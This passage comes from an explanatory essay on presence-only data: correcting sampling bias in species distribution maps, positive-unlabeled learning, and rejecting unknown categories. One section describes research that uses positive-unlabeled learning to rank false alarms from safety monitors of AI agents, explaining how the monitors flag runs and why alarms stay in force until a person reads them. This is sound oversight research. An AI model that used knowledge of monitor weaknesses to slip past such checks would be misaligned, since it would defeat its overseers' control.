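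Fithian and colleagues prefer to pool sightings with survey data. Surveyors can work mostly near a city without biasing the result, because they record more absences there as well as more presences. Comparing sightings with surveys of the same species therefore gives information about δ. The model lets α, β and γ differ between species but assumes that δ is the same for every species, so data on 35 well-surveyed species can correct the map of a 36th that nobody has surveyed. This treats the bias as depending more on people's habits than on the species of plant. The assumption would fail if, for instance, the people who collect one species live in Sydney and those who collect another live in Newcastle.

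They tested this by hiding whole blocks of land, about 31 by 37 kilometres, and predicting the surveys inside them. *Eucalyptus punctata* was a hard case because Sydney lies on the eastern edge of its range, and the uncorrected map placed the tree mostly near the city and the coast. The pooled model moved much of the predicted range inland. It ranked the hidden plots equally well whether it used all of that species' survey data or none. This is impressive because the assumption was not quite true, as *E. punctata* still had too many coastal sightings after the shared correction. The data also suggested that collectors put more effort into rarer species, so γ differs between species, and the abundance of an unsurveyed species remains unknown. The test treats the surveys as the truth, which is reasonable for eucalypts because they are large and don't move, but less so for mobile animals such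 as quolls.

### How well the maps predict surveys

Most tests report the AUC, which is the chance that a map gives a higher score to a random site where surveyors found the species than to a random site where they did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a map can do well without any information about α.

For years the standard test was a collection of data on birds, plants, mammals and reptiles from six regions of the world, described in Elith's *Presence-only and Presence-absence Data for Comparing Species Distribution Modeling Methods*. Valavi and colleagues used it in 2022 to compare 21 methods of mapping 225 species. They trained on between 5 and 5,822 sightings per species and tested against separate surveys. An average of several carefully tuned models performed best, followed by a version of random forests, which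 combine many decision trees. Maxent was close behind. Valavi and colleagues knew that sightings in some regions were biased, but they placed their background points at random to follow an influential 2006 study.

That decision mattered more than the choice of algorithm. *Applying the Maximum Entropy Principle to Neural Networks Enhances Multi-Species Distribution Models* (Ryckewaert, Marcos and colleagues, 2025) compared those results with others that used a target-group background on the same six regions. It also added DeepMaxent, a neural network that applies Maxent's principle to many species at once. Arens and colleagues made a similar comparison on their own, much larger dataset.

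| Model | Test data | AUC, random background | AUC, target-group background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxent | Six regions | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| Boosted regression trees | Six regions | 0.718 | 0.757 |
| DeepMaxent | Six regions | 0.720 | 0.767 |
| Neural network of Arens and colleagues | Global, plants | 0.801 | 0.855 |

The best model in the 2022 comparison scored 0.723, only 0.002 above Maxent, while changing the background raised scores by about 0.04 to 0.05. In Ontario, where the sightings are especially biased, changing the background raised Maxent's score from 0.587, not far above guessing, to 0.716. The paired figures for Maxent and for boosted trees come from separate studies with somewhat different settings. The figures for the two neural networks, which gained the most, don't have this problem.

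SAGE, a dataset by Arens and colleagues, has 89.8 million sightings of 5,771 plant species for training and 53,336 survey plots for testing. They are mainly concerned that an average over thousands of species hides the ones with poor data, so they calculate two numbers for each species. Sampling effort is the share of cells in the species' native range with a record of any plant in the dataset, and relative prevalence is the share of those visited cells with a record of that species. They then split the species at the median of each number and report results for the four groups separately. They also compute the AUC only within a species' native range. Otherwise, a model could score well on a plant that grows only in Morocco by correctly ruling out Canada.

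Random forests averaged 0.859, the best neural network 0.858 and Maxent 0.845. The network started at 0.833, and most of its improvement came from merging repeated records, choosing the background and reweighting the species. Making it bigger helped little. The gain was about 0.01 for frequently recorded plants in well-visited ranges and about 0.04 for rarely recorded plants in poorly visited ones. Corrections for recording bias thus seem to help most where the data are worst, and conservationists tend to need maps there.

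Even survey plots are an imperfect standard. The median plot in SAGE covers 100 square metres, while the model scores cells of one square kilometre, which are 10,000 times larger. A plant missing from the plot may still grow elsewhere in the cell. Arens and colleagues found that this mismatch changes the models' scores but not their ranking.

OCELOT, a model of 100,000 species by van Merriënboer and colleagues, addresses the shortage of records from places that hardly anyone visits. To reduce the influence of heavily visited places, the training data keep at most one record per species per day within about 600 metres, and a cell with 100 times as many records as another gets only ten times the weight. To test the model, the researchers withheld blocks of the Earth about 10 to 600 kilometres across from training and checked whether OCELOT could identify the cells in them where people had recorded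 each species. They counted every held-out cell equally, however many records it had.

The score in this test runs from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one, and is based only on the 500 highest-ranked cells for each species. A model that received only coordinates scored 0.076. Adding features computed from satellite images raised the score by 51%, to 0.115, though it was only 0.057 with the largest blocks. These scores may be low partly because the test data are also sightings, so a highly ranked cell counts as a mistake if the species lives there but nobody has reported it. Even so, a score of 0.057 is too low to justify concluding that a species is absent from a remote valley.

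### Acting on a low score

Suppose a developer may clear land, or a manager may place a Felixer, wherever the koala map scores low. The sightings are examples of the protected class, so where observers have missed koalas, the map errs towards allowing action that should be forbidden. A low score may mean that the habitat is poor, that few people go there, or, with a target-group background, that other mammals are plentiful.

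Even a correct low score is only relative to the best habitat. If the best habitat holds 50 koalas per square kilometre, a place with a tenth of the top score holds five per square kilometre, and clearing it would kill or displace them. If the best habitat holds one koala per 20 square kilometres, the same score means one koala per 200 square kilometres. The map is identical in both cases because α is unknown.

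A low score is stronger evidence of absence in places where many people have looked. Suppose koalas make up 1% of mammal records in the areas where they live. If a place has 20 mammal records and none is of a koala, this is weak evidence that koalas are absent, because 20 records from koala country would include no koala 82% of the time. With 300 records, the figure falls to 5%. The calculation assumes that the records are independent and that people report koalas there as readily as they do elsewhere, so it should count visits by different people rather than many records from one person's visit. How small the figure must be before anyone may act depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

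Most places don't have 300 records. There, the map still helps decide where to send surveyors first, and a high score is a good reason to keep the machine away in the meantime. The machine should not act on a low score in an unvisited place until somebody has looked, preferably more than once, because surveyors can miss koalas too.

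## How does positive-unlabeled learning use data that nobody has labelled?

Survey researchers, like ecologists, can have examples of one class and a large sample of everything else. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (Sang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a European survey about undeclared work. People who admit to such work form the labelled class. Those who deny it or decline to answer are left unlabelled, because some of them have done it too.

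Suppose a company wants a software agent to tidy 10,000 files, and the agent must never delete a legal record. These protected records are the labelled class. The company's lawyers have marked 50 of them but have not checked the other 9,950 files, which may contain more.

The company can train an ordinary classifier by treating every unmarked file as if it were not a legal record. The classifier will then estimate the probability that a file is marked, but the company needs the probability that it is a legal record. In 2008 Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed how to calculate the second probability from the first.

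### From "labelled" to "member"

Assume that the lawyers' marks fall on legal records completely at random. Every legal record then has the same chance, c, of having a mark, whatever it looks like. Write x for the features of a file. Only legal records have marks, so

P(labelled | x) = P(member | x) · P(labelled | member, x).

Under the assumption, the last factor equals c for every x, which gives Elkan and Noto's identity:

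P(labelled | x) = c · P(member | x).

The ordinary classifier estimates the left-hand side, and dividing its score by c gives the probability the company wants. If 4% of the files of one kind are marked and c is 0.5, then 8% of the files of that kind are legal records.

The scores are useful even when nobody knows c. As Bekker and Davis point out, multiplying by a constant doesn't change the order, so the files with the highest scores are the most likely to be legal records, and lawyers with limited time could review those first. But the agent needs a threshold, which depends on c. Suppose the company lets it delete files that have less than a 1% chance of being a legal record. The cut-off on the classifier's score is then 0.5% if c is 0.5, but only 0.05% if c is 0.05.

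### A hundred members or a thousand

The lawyers have marked 0.5% of the files. If the label frequency c is 0.5, the company has 100 legal records and the class prior is 1%. If c is 0.05, it has 1,000 and the class prior is 10%. The agent could wrongly delete 50 unmarked records in the first case and 950 in the second.

Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 files are legal records. If 900 of the unmarked records among them were instead worthless drafts that matched legal records in every feature the company has stored, only 100 files would be legal records, but all 10,000 would have the same features and marks as before. As with the clinic's diabetics, the data can't show which case is true. Sang and colleagues prove more generally that if one class prior fits the data, so does any smaller one, because the non-members may include a group that looks exactly like members.

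The data do set a lower limit on c. If the lawyers marked 20% of a large group of similar files, c must be at least 0.2, because a smaller c would mean that more than 100% of the group were legal records. The company would then have at most 250 legal records. The data can therefore put an upper limit on the size of the labelled class, but they can't show that the class contains anything beyond the files already labelled.

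To get a single answer, researchers add an assumption. Bekker and Davis list four, the strongest of which is that the classes don't overlap, so nothing outside the class looks like a member. A good classifier should then give every member a score of c and everything else zero. Elkan and Noto therefore estimated c by averaging the scores of labelled examples held out of training.

However, it is enough for one recognisable kind of item to contain only members. If every file with a court seal is a legal record, and the lawyers marked 30 of the 60 sealed files, then c is 0.5. A slightly weaker assumption allows any function of the features to pick out the pure group, instead of requiring fixed values of a few features. The weakest assumption, irreducibility, is only that the non-members don't contain a hidden group distributed exactly like the members. The 900 drafts would be such a group, so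 irreducibility assumes that they don't exist.

Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) observe in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that under all such assumptions, missing labels are explained as far as possible by a low label frequency. The estimated class is therefore the largest that fits the data, and it is too large if the assumption is false. This error is safer for the company, whose agent will spare some worthless drafts, but more dangerous for the babysitter with a list of safe foods and a year of receipts, who will count some unsafe foods as safe.

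Sang and colleagues propose a different kind of assumption, which concerns the ratio between how common a combination of features is among members and how common it is among non-members. They assume each feature multiplies this ratio by its own factor, whatever the other features are. If a signature multiplies it by 10 and a letterhead also multiplies it by 10, the two together must multiply it by 100. Many lookalike drafts among the non-members would break this pattern, because the ratio could then never get very high. At least two features must matter, since the pattern is about how features combine. The assumption fails when features interact, as they often do in real data.

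A small amount of checking can replace all of this theory. The lawyers could read 200 unmarked files chosen at random. They should find about one legal record if there are 100 such records in total, and about 19 if there are 1,000.

### Estimating mistakes without marked non-members

Dividing by c corrects a classifier after training. Other methods build the correction into the loss, the average penalty for wrong answers that training tries to minimise. Write π for the class prior. M⁺ is the average loss on members when the right answer is "member", and M⁻ is the average loss on the same members if the right answer were "non-member". N⁻ is the average loss on true non-members. The quantity to minimise is

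R = πM⁺ + (1 − π)N⁻.

Nobody has marked any non-members, so there is nothing from which to calculate N⁻ directly. But let U⁻ be the average loss over the whole population if every item counted as a non-member. The population consists of members and non-members, so U⁻ = πM⁻ + (1 − π)N⁻. Substituting this gives

R = πM⁺ + U⁻ − πM⁻.

The labelled examples supply M⁺ and M⁻, and a random sample of the population supplies U⁻. Wang and colleagues attribute this "unbiased risk estimator" to a 2015 paper by Marthinus du Plessis and colleagues.

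For example, let the loss be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and suppose that 10% of files are legal records. A classifier recognises 80% of the marked records and calls 12% of all files legal records. Then M⁺ is 0.2, M⁻ is 0.8 and U⁻ is 0.12, so R is 0.02 + 0.12 − 0.08 = 0.06. This matches the classifier's error rate, because it misses legal records that make up 2% of the files and wrongly flags another 4%.

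The estimate is right on average for any classifier chosen before looking at the data. But training looks for the classifier with the lowest estimate, and a large neural network can memorise its examples. Suppose the network classifies each marked file as a legal record and every file in a separate unlabelled sample as a non-record. Then M⁺ and U⁻ are both 0 and M⁻ is 1, so the estimate is −0.1. A perfect classifier scores 0, because its U⁻ is 0.1. The network that memorised the marks therefore gets the lower estimate, even though it would let the agent delete every unmarked legal record. Some common losses have no upper limit for a confident mistake, so with them the estimate can keep falling as the network becomes more certain about the marked files.

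The negative number is a sign that something has gone wrong, because U⁻ − πM⁻ stands for (1 − π)N⁻, which can't be less than zero. In 2017 Ryuichi Kiryo and colleagues proposed a non-negative version:

R = πM⁺ + max(0, U⁻ − πM⁻).

The memorising network now scores 0, the same as the perfect one, and memorising further does not lower its score. In practice, the algorithm checks the second term on each small batch of data and, if the term has fallen too low, takes a training step that raises it. However, the formula slightly overestimates the loss on average, because it cuts off negative errors and keeps positive ones.

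Both versions need the class prior, π, and a bad guess can make training favour a useless classifier over a perfect one. Suppose the company sets π at 1% when the truth is 10%. Training minimises the score, and a perfect classifier scores 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09, while one that never recognises a legal record scores 0.01. With this simple loss, the useless classifier scores lower whenever the assumed class prior is less than half the true one.

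### Finding reliable non-members first

Two-step methods do not need the class prior. They first look for unlabelled items that are very unlikely to be members, and then train an ordinary classifier to separate the labelled examples from these "reliable negatives". Most versions differ in how they choose these negatives. Some, for instance, group the data into clusters and take the clusters that contain no labelled example.

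One version hides some labelled examples, called "spies", in the unlabelled pool and trains a classifier that treats the whole pool as non-members. Any unlabelled item that scores below every spy becomes a reliable negative. Bekker and Davis warn that this needs plenty of labels. With 10 spies and random labelling, an unlabelled member has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below them all, because it is as likely as any spy to have the lowest score. If the company has 950 unmarked legal records, about 86 of them would become training examples of files that the agent may delete. With 100 spies the expected number falls to about nine, but the lawyers have marked only 50 files, too few to supply that many spies.

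Bekker and Davis recommend two-step methods when the classes are clearly separate, because these methods then work even if the labelled examples were not chosen quite at random. When the classes lie close together and the labelled examples were chosen at random, they prefer methods that use the class prior.

### When some members are likelier to get a label

Lawyers probably notice a signed contract more readily than an email that happens to matter in a lawsuit. The chance that a member has a label then depends on its features, and researchers write it e(x) and call it the propensity score. (Ecologists have the same problem when people report more koalas near roads.)

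Suppose the lawyers have marked half of the contracts that are legal records, but only 5% of the emails that are. Each marked contract then represents two legal records, and each marked email represents 20. If the 50 marks consist of 40 contracts and 10 emails, the company has about 80 contracts and 200 emails that are legal records. Emails make up a fifth of the marked records but 190 of the 230 unmarked legal records. A classifier trained on the assumption that the lawyers labelled at random would learn that emails are seldom legal records, and the agent would delete many of them.

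The correction weights each labelled example by 1/e(x), where e(x) is its propensity score. If e(x) is 0.05, a marked email counts as 20 members and as minus 19 non-members. The negative weight cancels out the 19 unmarked members it represents, which are counted as non-members in the pool. Bekker and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals the true loss on average if the propensity scores are correct.

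The error from a wrong score depends on the ratio of the true score to the assumed one. If a company assumes a score of 10% for emails when the true score is 5%, it counts each marked email as 10 protected emails and overlooks half of those that exist. If it assumes 2.5%, it counts each marked email as 40 and estimates twice as many as there are. The second error is larger, but it is on the cautious side for a protected class. Weighting can't help if the lawyers never look at emails, because there are then no marked emails to weight.

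Estimating the propensity score e(x) from the data requires another assumption, because lawyers may have marked few emails either because few are legal or because they overlooked some. Bekker and colleagues assume that the propensity score depends on fewer features than membership does. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which items are members, given the current scores, and re-estimating the scores, given the likely members.

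They tested it on eight datasets, adding four artificial features that affected an item's chance of being labelled, which ranged from 20% to 80%. The algorithm did significantly better than two methods that assume random labelling, and better than treating all unlabelled items as non-members. Treating them all as non-members sometimes beat the two random-labelling methods, which could label the wrong part of the data as members to reach the right total. The experiments favoured the new algorithm because it was given the features that affected labelling, whereas the company might not know what makes its lawyers notice a file.

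### Testing whether labels are random

*Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) proposes a statistical test of whether the labelled items were chosen at random from their class. The test scores every unlabelled item with an ordinary classifier and uses the class prior to estimate how many of these items belong to the class. It adds that many of the highest-scoring items to the labelled ones to form a presumed class, then assigns artificial labels at random within it, typically 300 times. If the real labelled items differ from the presumed class more than nearly all the artificially labelled sets do, the test rejects random labelling.

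Teisseyre and colleagues recommend measuring the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares each feature's distribution in the two groups. This version of the test kept false rejections within the intended 5% on all seven real datasets, but it was less consistent at detecting real bias. When labelling depended mildly on a single feature, it detected this 24% of the time on one dataset and every time on another. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that labelling is unbiased, and the researchers consider a missed bias more serious than a false rejection.

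The test also needs the class prior, and setting it too high often leads to false rejections. Even the correct prior isn't always enough. Suppose a company knows that 400 of its 1,000 files are legal records, and its lawyers have marked 50 of the 500 sales files and 150 of the 500 personnel files as records. The lawyers may have marked half of the records in each department, which would mean 100 in sales and 300 in personnel. Or each department may have 200 records, of which the lawyers marked a quarter in sales and three quarters in personnel. If the department is the only feature, both explanations fit the data perfectly. The test would reject random labelling in both cases, because it would fill its presumed class with personnel files, which have the higher scores. It works only when the features separate the classes well enough for the highest-scoring items to be the real members.

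### Choosing a model without the missing labels

When labelling is random, labelled examples held out of training show what share of the class a classifier recognises. The company can therefore estimate its wrongful-action rate from marked records alone, but it needs the class prior to estimate needless refusals. The babysitter can estimate needless refusals from labelled examples alone, but needs the prior to estimate wrongful actions. If the lawyers' marks are biased, the company's estimate applies only to the sort of record that lawyers notice.

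Developers also have to choose between many trained versions of a model, and researchers had often done this using true labels that would not exist in practice. Wang and colleagues tested 17 algorithms, choosing versions with true labels and with two substitute measures that need only labelled members and unlabelled items. The first, "proxy accuracy", is twice the class prior times the share of labelled examples that the model recognises, plus the share of the population that it rejects. On average this equals the true accuracy plus the class prior, so it ranks models in the same order as true accuracy. The second is an AUC that treats the unlabelled items as non-members and doesn't require the class prior.

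They also found that many comparisons had been unfair for another reason. The unbiased and non-negative formulas assume that the unlabelled pool is a random sample of the whole population, but benchmarks usually create the labelled set by removing members from the pool, which leaves too few behind. If 1,000 of 10,000 items are members and half of them receive labels, the remaining pool is 5.3% members, not 10%. Without a correction, these algorithms got worse as the number of labels grew. Putting the labelled examples back into the pool when calculating U⁻ fixes this.

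The results below come from one task built from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Dist-PU, from 2022, adjusts a model until its predictions match the class prior. Holistic-PU, from 2023, tracks how the predictions for each unlabelled item change during training.

| Algorithm | Accuracy, model chosen with true labels | Accuracy, model chosen by proxy accuracy | The same, with the pool corrected |
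|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic-PU | 81.8% | 50.2% | not applicable |
| Dist-PU | 83.6% | 81.6% | 87.1% |
| Non-negative estimator | 82.4% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Unbiased estimator | 82.0% | 80.2% | 85.9% |

Without the true labels, Holistic-PU did no better than guessing on a test set split evenly between the classes, while the other 16 algorithms each lost less than three percentage points. Correcting the pool changed the ranking more, moving Dist-PU from tenth place to first. But Dist-PU did poorly on a second CIFAR-10 task even with the correction. On that task, the correction raised the old unbiased estimator from 66% to 77%, within two points of the best. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best on every task and that some early, simple ones are still good choices. Because the classes were evenly split, the results are less informative about prohibitions, where the protected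 class may be a tiny share of the data.

*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, presents PUICL, a model that removes the need to train and choose a new model for each problem. PUICL is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It was trained on artificial datasets in which some members had labels and the training algorithm had access to the true class of everything else. Given a new table of labelled and unlabelled rows, it outputs a probability for each unlabelled row in a single pass. Each probability also depends on the other unlabelled rows, because the model uses the make-up of the pool as evidence.

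On 20 tasks made from real data, PUICL had an average AUC of 0.882, against 0.841 for the best of four older methods. Its accuracy was 80.2%, against 78.6% for the runner-up. However, the pools in these tasks were meant to have equal numbers of members and non-members. PUICL also assumes random labelling, because all its artificial training data was labelled that way. In training, the share of non-members ranged at most from 10% to 90% of the pool, so a company whose legal records make up 1% of its files is outside that range. PUICL does not estimate the class prior.

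### False alarms about software agents

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to programs that monitor AI agents. A monitor checks the record of an agent's actions and raises an alarm if they look unsafe. In four combinations of monitor and test data, 39% to 58% of the alarms were false. Someone has to read each alarm before dismissing it, and people who see many false ones may stop taking alarms seriously.

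The labelled class in this study is safe, or permitted, behaviour. For each combination, the researchers had 40 known safe runs that had raised no alarm. The runs that did raise alarms formed the unlabelled pool, which mixed safe and unsafe runs. The task was to rank these alarms for human reviewers, with the most likely false alarms first.

The monitor determines which safe runs get labels, so the labelling is not random. Every labelled run is one that the monitor let pass, while the safe runs in the unlabelled pool are exactly those that it flagged. A flagged run had no chance of getting a label, so the propensity score is zero for the safe runs that the algorithm needs to find in the pool. An algorithm trained in the usual way may learn to repeat the monitor's decisions.

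Yan and colleagues try to bridge this gap by altering the labelled examples. They shift the numerical representation of each safe run towards the boundary between runs that raise alarms and runs that don't, and trust the result less if the shift has to be large. They also reduce the penalty for giving a high safety score to an alarm that could plausibly be false. Three separately trained models then rank the alarms, and a final model learns from the middle of the three rankings. Finally, they adjust the order using similarities among alarms and safe runs.

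Of the 510 alarms in the main test, 239 were false. Reviewers who read the first 5% of each ranked list would read 27 alarms, about 13 of them false if the order were random. Ranking by the monitor's own score found 12 false alarms, so it didn't help, and an existing propensity-based algorithm also found 12. The best older positive-unlabeled method found 17, a language model asked to judge each alarm afresh found 18, and the new method found an average of 22.67 over three runs.

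The method doesn't recover the class prior. In its place, it uses a number that was between 1% and 2.4%, far below the true share of false alarms, and Yan and colleagues don't present this number as an estimate. A ranking can be useful without an estimate of the prior, but dismissing alarms automatically would require knowing how many of the top-ranked ones are genuine. About four of the first 27 were genuine. In a larger test with 4,054 alarms, of which only 638 were false, the first 5% contained 94 false alarms and more than 100 genuine ones. Dismissing those unread would treat over 100 unsafe runs as safe, so the researchers leave every alarm in force until a person has read it.

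## How can a classifier reject a category it has never seen?

Positive-unlabeled learning can find unmarked members of a class only if the unlabelled data contains some. Suppose an image recogniser trained on photographs of cats and foxes is shown a quoll, an animal absent from both its labelled and unlabelled training data. The right answer is "neither", but an ordinary classifier can only choose between "cat" and "fox".

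### Why confidence can be high on something new

Most image classifiers compute a score z for each known class and convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(class k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all known classes).

Softmax probabilities always add up to 1, so the known classes share all of the probability even when none of them fits. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* that softmax measures which known class fits best, not whether any of them fits well. It depends only on the differences between scores. A cat that scores 10 for "cat" and 5 for "fox" therefore gets the same 99.3% probability of being a cat as a quoll that scores 1 and −4, although both of the quoll's scores are far lower.

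A classifier's confidence can even rise as inputs become less like its training data. Suppose a classifier uses only shoulder height, and its score for "fox" exceeds its score for "cat" by 0.2 for every centimetre above 30. It then assigns "fox" a probability of 73% for an animal 35 cm tall, and nearly 100% for a kangaroo 150 cm tall.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of neural network becomes highly confident about inputs far from its training data. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its class scores change at a constant rate. A straight line outward eventually stays in one region, so in almost every direction the gaps between scores keep growing and confidence in some class approaches 100%. The theorem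 assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, so it doesn't directly cover photographs, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) remedies the problem by adding an extra class whose probability comes to dominate far from the training data.

Models that match pictures to written names also have this problem. *TerraIncognita* (2025), a benchmark for discovering insect species, describes them as biased towards known classes because they choose from a limited list of names.

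### Open space risk

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the problem its first formal definition. A system trained on a class of interest and some other known classes has to recognise the class of interest and reject everything else, including classes it was never trained on. In the paper's example, a dog recogniser trained against frogs and birds draws a flat boundary between the dogs and the rest. It accepts everything on the dogs' side, including a raccoon whose features are far from those of any dog.

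They call the region far from all training data "open space", and define open space risk as the share of what the classifier accepts that lies there:

open space risk = (volume of accepted open space) / (volume of all accepted space).

Suppose a cat recogniser accepts every animal taller than 20 cm, the scale ends at 200 cm, and the training cats fill the range from 20 to 35 cm. Of the 180 cm it accepts, 165 cm contains no training cats, so its open space risk is 92%. With an upper limit of 40 cm, only 5 cm of the accepted 20 cm would be open space, and the risk would fall to 25%. The scale needs an end because these ranges could otherwise be infinite. For several known classes, *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) counts all the space that the classifier would assign to any of them.

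Scheirer and colleagues train a classifier to minimise open space risk plus a multiple of its error on the training data. Open space is the region far from the training examples, so the method needs a definition of "far". One later definition, which *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) reviews, draws a ball of radius r around every training example and treats everything outside the balls as open space.

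Open space risk measures volume, not how many animals fall within it. A recogniser that accepts only what lies inside the balls has zero open space risk, but it will still fire on any quoll that falls inside one.

### Thresholds on confidence and distance

The simplest way to reject unknowns is to keep the ordinary classifier and refuse any item whose largest softmax probability is below a threshold. As with one-class methods, a designer can use held-out photographs of known classes to set the rate of needless refusals, but not the rate of wrongful actions.

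Another score, called energy, is the logarithm of the sum of exp(z), and it keeps the information that softmax discards. It is about 10 for the cat above and about 1 for the quoll, so a threshold of 5 would separate them. But an unknown animal won't necessarily have low scores.

Distance methods use the network's features, which are the numbers it computes just before the class scores. They average the features of each known class and reject an item that is too far from every average. The Mahalanobis distance also accounts for how much each feature varies within a class. If cats' lengths typically vary by 5 cm and their heights by 2 cm, an extra 6 cm of height is three times the usual variation and counts as farther from the average than an extra 6 cm of length.

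*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither approach tests whether an item is new. Low confidence means that the classifier can't choose between known classes. A blurred animal that could be a cat or a fox gets a low softmax probability, so the Felixer would hold its fire, even though it is allowed to fire on both. Distance fails because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training hadn't required it to tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

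In larger networks, keeping only the most useful combinations of features could improve the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding these combinations required examples of the unknowns, and those that worked best for one set of unknowns did worse on others. A designer who doesn't know what the system will encounter therefore can't choose the best combinations in advance.

### How OpenMax works

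Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, modified softmax so that a network could answer "unknown". Their method, OpenMax, takes a trained network's full list of class scores for each training image. The full list contains more information than the top score because a photograph of a hammerhead shark also gets fairly high scores for other sharks and for whales, and a low one for baseballs. For each class, OpenMax averages the lists of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures each image's distance from this average and fits a curve to the largest distances (the top 20 in their experiments). The curve converts any distance into an estimated chance that an image is an outlier for that class.

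When a new image arrives, OpenMax reduces the scores of the top few classes in proportion to these chances, and assigns the total removed to an extra class called "unknown". It then applies softmax to all the scores, including the new one. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an animal scores 8 for "cat" and 3 for "fox". Softmax alone would give "cat" a probability of 99.3%. But the animal's list of scores is unusual for a cat, and the curve gives a 75% chance that it is an outlier. If OpenMax adjusts only the top class, it cuts the score for "cat" from 8 to 2 and gives the other 6 to "unknown". The probability of "unknown" is then about 94%. If the outlier chance were 10%, the scores would be 7.2 for "cat", 3 for "fox" and 0.8 for "unknown", and the probability of "cat" would be about 98%.

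Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from 1,000 known categories, 15,000 from 360 unknown ones, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which networks classify with great confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, measured in the space of class scores. However, they acknowledged that OpenMax may fail to reject an unknown class closely related to a known one, such as another kind of shark, because their scores are too similar.

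### Near and far unknowns

Researchers call an unknown "far" if it is clearly different from every known class, as a baseball is from a shark, and "near" if it resembles one of them. Chen and colleagues tested near unknowns with a standard collection of bird photographs, using 100 species as known classes and another 100 as unknowns. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network that they left unchanged. The classifier accepted a bird as known if its softmax confidence passed a threshold. It wrongly accepted 16.3% of all photographs of unknown species, and 44.2% of those it classified with at least 90% confidence.

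The two rates describe the same mistakes. The classifier rejected more than half of the birds in the confident group, so the threshold must have been above 90%. Every unknown bird it accepted was therefore in that group, which must have contained about 37% of the unknowns (0.163 divided by 0.442). So the classifier was at least 90% confident in a species that had to be wrong for more than a third of the photographs of unknown species.

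| Method | Known birds refused | Unknown birds accepted | Accepted among unknowns with confidence of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, default threshold | 23.8% | 16.3% | 44.2% |
| Softmax, stricter threshold | 41.1% | 9.7% | 26.1% |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | 41.1% | 11.6% | 19.8% |

Chen and colleagues' own method checks whether there is enough evidence that a photograph shows the predicted species. For example, the photograph must be close to training photographs of that species, and closer to them than to those of other species. At the same rate of refusals, this method made fewer mistakes than plain softmax in the confident group but slightly more overall. Chen and colleagues focus on confident mistakes because people often review only the uncertain cases. Nobody reviews a Felixer's decisions, so the overall mistake rate matters more there.

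A better image network didn't remove the problem. On photographs of aircraft, switching from an older network to DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the softmax classifier accepted and named correctly from 10% to 50%, but it also raised false acceptances among confident unknowns from 48% to 87%. Unknowns far from the known categories were much easier to reject. Chen and colleagues tested the bird version of their own method on photographs of textures, and it accepted none of them.

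Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, found the same pattern in insects from Central America. With a network trained only on known species, the AUC for separating known from unknown was 0.967 when the unknowns were not moths, 0.947 when they were species from other regions, and 0.929 when they were local species. They then added labelled photographs of other species and linked each to the known species it most resembled, so the network in effect learned to distinguish each known species from similar ones. With some further additions, this raised the AUC for local unknowns to 0.958. Adding each photograph's location raised the AUC for species from other regions from 0.987 to 0.997, but for local species only from 0.958 to 0.960, because they live in the same area as the known species.

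### When rejection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* whether any algorithm could reliably reject categories it has never seen. The learner trains only on examples of known classes, but in use it meets both known and unknown items. They count it as reliable if, as the number of training examples grows, its error approaches the lowest error of any rule it could choose, whatever the unknown items are.

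If the unknowns can be anything, learning when to reject them is impossible for any family of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Suppose some quolls have the same measurements as some cats. Whether it is better to accept or reject such an animal depends on how common quolls are, and photographs of cats don't show that.

Even if no unknown item coincides with a known one, learning is still impossible when the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, sets no limit on how many different items a rule may accept, and includes, for each item, a rule that rejects it. The unknown items can then lie in gaps between the known ones, and a finite sample isn't enough to locate the gaps.

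Fang and colleagues also found conditions that restore learnability:

- If there are finitely many possible inputs and no unknown coincides with a known item, a large enough network can learn to reject. Digital photographs technically qualify, but the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 360,000 digits.
- If the known data can follow only finitely many distributions, and measurements are bounded, rejection is learnable exactly when one rule is close to the best possible on the known data and on every set of unknowns that might accompany them. If cats are 25 to 35 cm tall and every possible unknown is above 45 cm, "accept up to 40 cm" is such a rule. A single possible species 30 cm tall would rule it out.
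- If a minimum distance separates known from unknown items, rejection is learnable with a suitable family and bounded measurements. This covers far unknowns. They describe the feasibility of detecting near ones as an open question.

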